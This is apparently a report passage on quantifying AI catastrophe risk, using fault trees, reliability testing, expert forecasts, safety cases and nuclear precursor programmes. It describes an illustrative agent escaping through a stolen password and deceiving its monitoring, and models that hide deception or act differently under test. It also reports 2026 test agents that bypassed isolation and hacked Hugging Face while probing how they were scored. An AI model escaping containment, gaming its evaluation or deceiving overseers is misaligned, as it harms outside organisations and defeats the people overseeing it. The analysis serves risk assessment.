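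Under Bostrom's assumptions, people of different ages would want very different launch dates for superintelligence. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that he expects superintelligence to give everyone, and so would lose almost nothing by waiting a year. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, the 20-year-old should probably want to wait decades. An 85-year-old may have a 10% chance of dying within the year, and by the same calculation should prefer an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%. Each could decide separately whether to take a drug, but superintelligence would have one launch date for both.

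Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. But favouring them would still impose a risk of death on young people who would rather wait.

Governments do impose some risks without everyone's agreement, such as the risk to people who live near a refinery. The case for imposing a risk may be stronger for AI if a cure for ageing would reach everyone, because many of a refinery's neighbours get little from it. But people who could not afford the cure would bear the risk of an AI disaster for other people's benefit.

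### People who are not yet born

A model that counts only people alive today treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that this is true of his model. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left, and Jones says this could justify lower limits on risk.

His model does include future generations, and giving them more weight can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical progress, the added weight lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

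That result applies only if the alternative is never using AI. If society can adopt AI later, most future generations will get the benefits anyway. Suppose humanity will last another million years if it avoids extinction. A ten-year delay then loses 1 part in 100,000 of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

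Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* discusses Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's argument for giving the future this much weight. The two philosophers argue that the future is so much larger than the present that the best ways of improving it are probably vastly better than the best ways of helping people now. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that the possibility of extinction exempts AI from the ordinary trade-offs made in housing or medical policy.

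Bostrom's critics also question whether people alive today care only about their own lives. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka pointed out that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste beyond the lifetimes of most of their citizens. He added that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on people alive now than on the distant future. He also said he was exploring one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth.

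Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But someone who doesn't consider extinction uniquely bad can still want their grandchildren to have a future. Even a small concern for people not yet born would favour a longer delay than Bostrom's calculation does, as long as the delay makes AI safer.

### Never, now or later

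Even if AI's expected benefits exceed its risks, launching it later and more safely may be better. Britain's ALARP rule similarly requires a company to keep its plant's risks "as low as reasonably practicable", even if the plant already does more good than harm.

Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. After ten years, the risk would be about 7%. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many people would die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which he gets by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left on average. But about 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are far from old age, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than his model assumes.

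The table uses his other assumptions to calculate how many more years an average person could expect to live:

| Choice | Chance of killing everyone | Years left if 2.5% die each year | Years left if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None | 40 | 40 |
| Launch now | 20% | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Launch in ten years, no safer | 20% | 880 | 1,040 |
| Launch in ten years, after safety research | 7% | 1,020 | 1,210 |

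For the last figure, about 92% of people survive the ten-year wait, and the launch has a 93% chance of success. Multiplying 1,400 years by both percentages gives about 1,200 years, and the average person also lives nearly ten years during the wait.

At Bostrom's death rate, launching now is better than waiting ten years. Using the actual death rate reverses this result and raises the best delay under his formula from eight months to about eleven years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter than that because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, and it would also be shorter if life after superintelligence were much better as well as longer.

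At either death rate, a delay that brings no safety progress is worse than launching now. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

Pausing can also increase the risk. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or that faster chips might make progress more sudden when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He considers it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause to work on safety while it is still ahead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but it may therefore last only a few months.

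If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay, so a longer pause would be justified. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. It would be 6.3 years if other medical advances had already reduced the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence. Critics of dangerous virus research similarly argued that only its extra benefit over safer research should count. If less dangerous AI systems could find many of the same cures, a company could not use those cures to justify the risk of a more dangerous system.

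## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to apply a limit?

To apply the British line for chemical plants to an AI model, a regulator would need to know whether the model's yearly chance of killing a million people is above or below 1 in 100 million. There are no past events of this kind to count, so the chance has to be calculated. Engineers have done this for reactor meltdowns since the 1970s, and several research groups have now tried similar methods on AI.

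### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works back from a disaster to its causes. Engineers ask what would have to go wrong for the disaster to happen, then what would have to go wrong to cause each of those failures, and stop when they reach failures whose frequency they can estimate. If several failures must all occur, they meet at an AND gate, and engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, they meet at an OR gate. An event tree works forward from a first failure through each safeguard that might stop it, with one branch if the safeguard works and another if it fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces fault trees to the nuclear industry.

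Suppose a company wants to know how likely an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, is to copy itself to outside computers and cause a catastrophe. All the probabilities here are invented. The fault tree for the escape has three parts, joined by an AND gate:

- The agent tries to copy itself out. The chance of this is 1 in 100 a year.
- It finds a way out, through either a gap in the network filter (5%) or a stolen staff password (5%). The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.
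- The company's monitoring misses the attempt (10%).

The yearly chance of an escape is 0.01 × 0.0975 × 0.1, or about 1 in 10,000. The company can also use the tree to choose what to fix. Closing the gap in the filter would only halve the risk, because escape using the password would still be possible. Better monitoring would reduce the risk from both routes.

The event tree then follows the escaped copy. Suppose the company fails to shut it down 10% of the time, and outside defenders fail to stop it 10% of the time after that:

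| What happens after the escape | Share of escapes | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| The company shuts the copy down | 90% | about 1 in 11,000 |
| The company fails, but outside defenders stop the copy | 9% | about 1 in 110,000 |
| Both fail, and there is a catastrophe | 1% | about 1 in a million |

The last figure assumes that the monitoring, the shutdown and the outside defence fail independently. Each fails 10% of the time, so all three fail together in 1 attempt in 1,000. But suppose that in one attempt in ten the agent uses a form of deception that beats each safeguard 91% of the time, and that in the other nine each safeguard fails 1% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time on average, so testing them separately would give the same results, but all three now fail together in about 7.5% of attempts. The chance of a catastrophe rises 75-fold, to about 1 in 14,000 a year.

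Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one assumes that every earlier step has gone wrong. In the second version, the company's chance of failing to shut down an agent that has already fooled the monitoring is 83%, not 10%. The company would find this hard to measure because it would rarely see an agent get that far.

### What researchers have calculated for AI

Engineers can break a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these. A model may also fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis. They compare assessing an AI model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

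Probabilistic risk assessment means analysis with fault trees, event trees and similar tools. Wisakanto and colleagues designed a version for AI in which assessors trace paths from a model's abilities to harm in society. The assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

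Bands show uncertainty better than exact figures when data are so scarce, but they may be too wide to compare with a limit. If a path to disaster has five steps, each with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole path is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000. The British figure of 1 in 100 million is inside that range, so a regulator could not tell whether the model met the limit.

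The most detailed calculations so far concern cybercrime. In December 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit that had graded companies' safety frameworks, published nine models of different kinds of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying four factors:

- the number of attackers
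- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

They first estimated these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular hacking problem from a standard test. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and guessed again. Finally, they used a computer to draw many random values from the experts' ranges and show how uncertain the total was.

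Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The estimates for the other eight came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five imaginary experts. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, where the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk from AI than the imaginary ones did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. One human expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

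In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the total risk. In the other two it seemed to lower it, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the results so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

A later paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), estimated that cybercrime would cause about $68 billion more damage a year if anyone could use an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, and it had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 tries. The calculation started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nearly three-quarters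 of the added damage would come from common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the extra attacks and their success rates. They also left out any help that AI gives defenders. They are most confident in a weaker conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion in damage a year. Even with the lowest figure for cybercrime, their method gives about $14 billion.

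When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to estimate a probability. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply information, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with some of the later, more practical stages. Their fault tree still shows why those stages matter. If an attack needs two physical steps that each succeed 1 time in 1,000, perfect information can't raise its chance of success above 1 in a million. But they warn that some stages can be completed in several ways, and an analyst who counts only one way will underestimate the risk.

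Cybercrime is the AI harm that most resembles a drug's side effects, because it happens many times a year and victims, police and insurers record some of the cases. Researchers have mostly described how a single catastrophe could happen without estimating its probability. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out step-by-step paths to six kinds of disaster, including sudden and gradual loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the probability of an AI catastrophe from the probability that humanity would avoid permanent ruin afterwards, and gives no number for either. Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of historical data makes loss of control especially hard to measure, and that a single score can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

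### Why testing can't supply the missing numbers

Aviation regulators allow a catastrophic system failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show this by testing alone. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing would take far too long to establish the reliability of life-critical software.

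A shorter version, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also rejects a popular method of estimating very low failure rates, which is to multiply the rates of separately written programs. If three teams each write a version of a program, and each version fails once in 1,000 hours, multiplying gives a rate of once in a billion hours for all three failing together. This assumes that the versions fail independently, which experiments can't confirm at such low rates. An AI company that uses one model to check another relies on the same assumption.

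Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the reliability people demand of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the demand for fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-critical electronics also recognises that very high reliability is hard to show by statistical testing.

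A long run without failures is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people might expect. Suppose engineers know nothing about a program's failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for 10,000 hours without failing, its chance of running another 10,000 hours without failing is only 50%.

AI companies can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But a million copies in use would complete nearly 9 billion hours a year. If each had a catastrophic failure once in a billion hours, there would be about nine catastrophes a year. To show that the whole group met the British limit of 1 in 100 million a year, a company would have to run all million copies for 300 million years without a catastrophe.

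A test also predicts failures only in conditions like those of the test. Engineers can list the speeds, altitudes and temperatures that an aircraft will meet, but a general-purpose model will get requests that nobody has thought of. Some will come from attackers, who can reword a request that the model refuses. If a safeguard lets through 1 attempt in 100 and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Once a method works, the attacker can repeat it or publish it, and the failure rate measured before release no longer applies.

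A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues list ways an AI system can change its behaviour, including by reasoning about its own situation.

### The analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose that an expert panel calculates a 1 in a billion chance of disaster. The panel may have made a mistake, and if the chance of a mistake is much higher than 1 in a billion, it matters more than the answer. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), partly in response to fears that a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. They wrote the total probability as

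P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

If the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100, the total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the panel's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the panel redesigned the system and calculated a risk of 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

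A flaw could be a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out, or a slip in the arithmetic. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American weapons designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. It added a great deal, and the bomb released about 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The wartime physicists who had calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were right, but to an outsider their work would have looked much like that of the Castle Bravo designers.

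Mistakes are also fairly easy to find in published calculations of catastrophic risk, including Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for pandemic deaths and Houlden's code on pausing AI. In the dispute over virus research, Ron Fouchier calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread less than once in 33 billion years. Even a 1% chance that his critics' lowest estimate was right instead, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year, would raise the total risk to about 1 in a million a year.

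The formula doesn't produce a reliable estimate, because the chance of a flaw in the analysis and the risk if there is one are also guesses. An analysis can also be too pessimistic, but if the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, correcting for pessimism can lower it by at most 1 in a billion, while correcting for optimism can raise it by far more. Checks by separate teams help, as long as the teams don't all rely on the same assumption.

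To show that a model met the British limit, a company would therefore need more confidence in its own analysis than is ever justified for a technology this new. For example, if the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000 when the analysis is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000.

Showing that a model exceeds the limit is much easier. Suppose a rough analysis gives a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths. Even if a regulator gave the analysis only a 1% chance of being right, and assumed there was no risk if it was wrong, the yearly risk would still be 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the limit. So a regulator could use calculations to reject a model but could hardly ever use them alone to clear one.

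### Calculated and actual reactor meltdowns

Nuclear reactors are the best check on such calculations, because engineers have estimated the chance of severe core damage for decades and some cores have melted. A large US government study in 1975 estimated the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Later studies of individual plants mostly gave figures between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

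The world's power reactors have accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. In that time there have been three major accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, making five in total. This gives about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000.

| Calculated chance per reactor each year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
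|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record fits a risk of 1 in 10,000 quite well but would be very surprising if the average risk had been 1 in 100,000. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the engineers, because the 1975 study covered two American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was a very different type. Operators also improved their plants after each accident, so the lower figures for today's reactors may be right. However, the count leaves out several early and experimental reactors whose fuel partly melted.

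The Fukushima accident shows that a risk analysis can fail even if its arithmetic is correct. A fault tree can show how likely a pump and its backup are to break down in the same week. But the plant's owner had underestimated how high a tsunami could be, so a low calculated frequency of pump failures did not mean the plant was safe.

Overall, nuclear engineers' risk estimates seem to have been right to within a factor of about ten. An error of that size would matter little if a calculated risk was thousands of times below a limit. But the engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, and even this rough check on their estimates took more than 30 years and three disasters. AI analysts have no comparable records, and a catastrophe could be the first check on their estimates.

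### What experts believe

Without records, an estimate depends mostly on people's initial beliefs. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts two ways to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. A frequentist, who derives probability only from observed cases, may put the probability at zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and adjusts it as evidence arrives.

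An estimate of zero would be useless for a catastrophe, and a Bayesian estimate would hardly change as years passed without one. Suppose one analyst starts with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and gives that belief the weight of 100 years of observation. After ten years without a catastrophe, the estimate falls only to 1 in 110. Another analyst who starts at 1 in a million, with the weight of a million years of observation, will still be at about 1 in a million. Both have seen the same evidence, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 9,000.

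Surveys of experts show how widely these beliefs differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030. They thought several would still have at least a 10% chance after practical safety measures. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those years would be above 85%.

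The study's definition of a catastrophe partly explains these high figures. It includes events that kill more than a million people, but also financial losses above $100 billion, a fifth of the yearly cost of cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues use. The risks probably also overlap, since one disaster could count under several headings. A regulator can't compare the 10% with a limit on deaths without knowing how much of it is the chance of a purely financial loss.

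Forecasts of mass death are lower but still disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in particular dangers and for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives these medians for AI by 2100:

| Event caused by AI | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
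| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their forecasts barely moved closer together. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, which makes them old by AI standards. In the 2023 survey used in the refinery comparison, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 5% to 10%.

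It is hard to know whose estimates to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already worry about its dangers are more likely to make a career of studying them. Few people have a practical sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so some may write 1% when they mean "very unlikely".

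Both forecasts, however, are far above the limit set by the British line. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the specialists' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. The line, extended to 8 billion deaths, would allow 1 in 800 billion a year. The lower forecast is about 40 million times that limit, so the risk would still exceed it even if the superforecasters' estimate were a million times too high.

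Expert forecasts can support the general conclusion that AI as a whole does not meet the standards for major hazards and deserves a large effort to make it safer. But a regulator can't use them to decide whether a particular model should be released, because they cover every company and every future model for most of a century, and there is no agreed way to work out one release's share of the risk.

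### Deciding without a reliable probability

Rough estimates can still help people choose between options, because some errors cancel out. Suppose one set of safeguards lets through 1 dangerous request in 100 and another lets through 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows whether ten groups or 10,000 will try to misuse the AI, but in either case the second set would make the risk ten times lower than the first. Murray and colleagues hope defenders will use their models this way, to see which stages of an attack AI makes easiest and protect those first.

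Rankings are less reliable when the estimates being compared have different errors. A company comparing cyberattacks with loss of control would have some records of the first and almost none of the second, so the ranking could depend entirely on guesses. Anterola and colleagues found that restricting a model to approved customers would be much safer than releasing it to everybody, but they assumed how much each kind of access reduces the danger. By their figures, harmful use would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added damage down to $1 billion a year. They leave it to independent audits to determine whether any real approval system achieves this. A ranking also can't show that the best option is safe enough.

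Another possibility is a safety case, which can include calculations but doesn't have to reduce the argument for a system's safety to one number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers begin a safety case while designing the system and update it until the system is retired. To argue that an engine is safe, a company might cite the choices it made about materials and design at every stage, as well as tests such as firing birds into the engine.

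Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI usually start only once the model is finished. The developer then tests it for dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. They think this would not be enough in any other safety-critical industry. A test that finds nothing can also rule out only fairly common failures. In one published example, the developer bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two.

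AI safety cases would improve if developers started them earlier, for example by explaining how they chose the training data to keep out dangerous knowledge. But developers can't explain a model's behaviour from its design as an engineer can explain an engine's, because they didn't design most of what it learned. People can also agree on an argument in words while disagreeing about the numbers. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 policy on chemical and biological weapons calls for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. The policy doesn't state beforehand which test results would show this. Someone still has to decide how large an increase is significant, and a reader who thinks of 1 in 100 could accept the same sentence as one who thinks of 1 in a million.

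Fixed requirements, such as aviation's rule against single failures that could cause a catastrophe, do not use probabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. They recommend the same combination for AI.

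Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee about a model's behaviour. An engineer can show that an aircraft with two independent valves doesn't depend on either one, but developers understand too little of how a model's billions of weights produce its behaviour to show that it will never help with a weapon. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on provably safe AI systems.

For now, guarantees are more realistic for the equipment around a model than for the model itself. A company could keep its most dangerous model on computers with no physical connection to the internet. Like the containment building around a nuclear reactor, this barrier would stay in place whatever happened inside. Inspectors could check the cables without understanding the model. But people would still carry the model's answers out of the building, and the company could not sell access to it online.

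## Can smaller AI incidents give warning, as adverse event reports do for drugs?

Regulators have no AI catastrophes to count, but they have a growing number of smaller incidents. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. Drug regulators learn from small numbers of injured patients, and AI regulators could learn in a similar way about harms that happen many times on a small scale, but not about a harm whose first full case is a catastrophe.

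### AI harms that regulators can count

Some AI harms are much like drug side effects. A chatbot may tell many people to take the wrong dose of a medicine, and criminals may use a model to write thousands of fraudulent emails. Each case harms one person or a few, so a regulator can collect reports and act before most of the harm happens.

Suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million medical questions a month, and 1 answer in 100,000 puts somebody in hospital. If doctors report a tenth of those 100 cases, the regulator will have ten reports after a month. Disproportionality analysis, which compares a product's reports with those for other products, could then show whether one company's model stands out. The company's logs would also show how many medical questions people had asked, whereas drug regulators often don't know how many patients took a drug.

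Finding people to make the reports is harder. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers strengthen the FDA's monitoring of drugs, and that AI has few people with similar professional duties. The person harmed is also often not the user. A fraud victim can't tell whether a model wrote the email, or which one, so banks and police would have to help. Nobody keeps central logs for a model that people run on their own computers.

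These methods are of little use against a virus that someone makes with AI help, or an AI system that its operators can't stop:

| Harm | Would smaller cases come first? | What a regulator could count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Yes, many | Patients harmed per million answers |
| Fraud | Yes, many | Victims and money lost |
| Cyberattacks | Usually, but a single attack on a power grid could be a disaster | Attacks, and failed attempts on vital systems |
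| Engineered pandemic | Perhaps not | Attempts that somebody stopped |
| Loss of control | Perhaps not | Agents that got past some of their safeguards |

For pandemics and loss of control, regulators would have to rely on precursors, events in which only some of the steps that lead to a disaster occur. Nuclear regulators have studied precursors for more than 40 years.

### How close a reactor came to a meltdown

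The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Reactor owners have to report certain faults and shutdowns. NRC staff screen the reports and, for the more serious ones, calculate the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is generally a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000.

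On 10 August 2020, a storm with gusts above 100 miles per hour hit Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant in Iowa. It damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources, and the reactor shut down automatically. Reactor fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown, so two emergency diesel generators powered the cooling systems for about 25 hours. During the night, debris blocked a filter in one generator's cooling water. Operators bypassed the filter, the generator kept running, and the fuel was not damaged.

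Hunter (2021), in *Final ASP Analysis*, calculated how close the plant had come to core damage. The analysis treated the failures that had actually happened as certain, including the loss of outside power and the blocked filter. Most equipment that had worked kept its usual chance of failing. Both generators had run for a day, for example, but the analysis still included the chance that neither would. Hunter then added up every path to core damage in the plant's event tree:

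| What else would have had to go wrong | Chance per 10,000 such storms | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators and both steam-driven pumping systems fail, and power does not return within 30 minutes | 2.3 | 35% |
| Both generators fail, operators can't vent the containment, and power does not return within 12 hours | 0.9 | 15% |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable ones | 0.6 | 10% |
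| Both generators fail, and operators don't declare a long blackout, which is the step that brings in portable equipment | 0.5 | 8% |
| All other paths | 2.2 | 33% |

The total is about 6.5 in 10,000. Allowing for uncertainty in the failure rates raised the average to 8 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,250, with a likely range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500.

The result also depended on assumptions. If the analysis had left out the portable pumps and generators that US plants acquired after Fukushima, the probability would have been about 1 in 130. The NRC's first estimate was 1 in 1,000, which would have made the storm a "significant" precursor, a class that the agency reports to Congress. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* explains that staff revised the analysis after comments from the plant's owner and an industry group, partly about when outside power could have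 returned.

Even so, the estimate was good enough to act on. The NRC calculated what a similar storm would do at eight other plants, as its *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* describes, and sent the lessons to the whole industry. The analysis also showed that Duane Arnold was especially vulnerable because it had only two emergency generators and no neighbouring reactor from which to borrow power.

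*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors at US plants from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Simply counting precursors would have hidden most of this difference in risk, because the Iowa storm would have counted the same as a faulty valve.

The programme can't measure a path that is missing from the event tree, and it needs failure rates for the equipment that worked. AI companies have no such rates for their safeguards, so they can describe a precursor but can't yet calculate how close it came to a disaster.

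### Low injury rates before the Texas City explosion

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones too, which is true only if both have the same causes.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigated the accident, all 15 died in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the equipment that released the liquid.

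BP had paid close attention to personal safety, or preventing falls, burns and other injuries to workers. The inquiry found that this focus on the injury rate had given a misleading picture of process safety, or preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Handrails and gloves reduce injuries but don't stop a tower from overflowing when its level gauge is faulty, so even an accurate injury rate doesn't measure the risk of an explosion.

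Better warnings were available before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes earlier incidents in which towers overfilled, and a 2002 study that warned of a major accident at the site. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) also reports many releases of hazardous material and 23 deaths in the previous 30 years. Carolyn Merritt, the CSB's chairman, said that BP's executives and directors either did not get the relevant audits or did not respond to them, according to Claims Journal (2007). The US workplace safety agency made a similar mistake. The inquiry criticized it for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports.

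The oil industry has since adopted separate indicators for process safety. A 2010 standard from the American Petroleum Institute sorts them into four tiers. The top two cover larger and smaller leaks, the third covers events that place demands on a safety system, and the fourth covers routine work, such as whether inspections are overdue. Refinery managers can therefore see defences weakening before an explosion.

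An AI company that looks only at its most common complaints could repeat BP's mistake. If its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice less often each year, patients are safer, but the company has learned nothing about whether its agents would stay inside a test environment.

A falling count may not mean that the behaviour it measures has become rarer. The former refinery risk assessor who wrote for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when it is needed. Developers could train a model until it passes their tests for deception, but this training can also teach the model to conceal deception. The developers would then see fewer failures but might have a more dangerous model.

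### AI agents that attacked outside organisations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to do well in the test, not to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

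Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers. When OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The behaviour behind this incident had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. As at Texas City, nobody with the power to stop the work acted on the warnings.

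OpenAI has since published a technical report and a plan for tighter network controls, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a single process for handling incidents. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse what happened. Their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of the period when the warning signs appeared.

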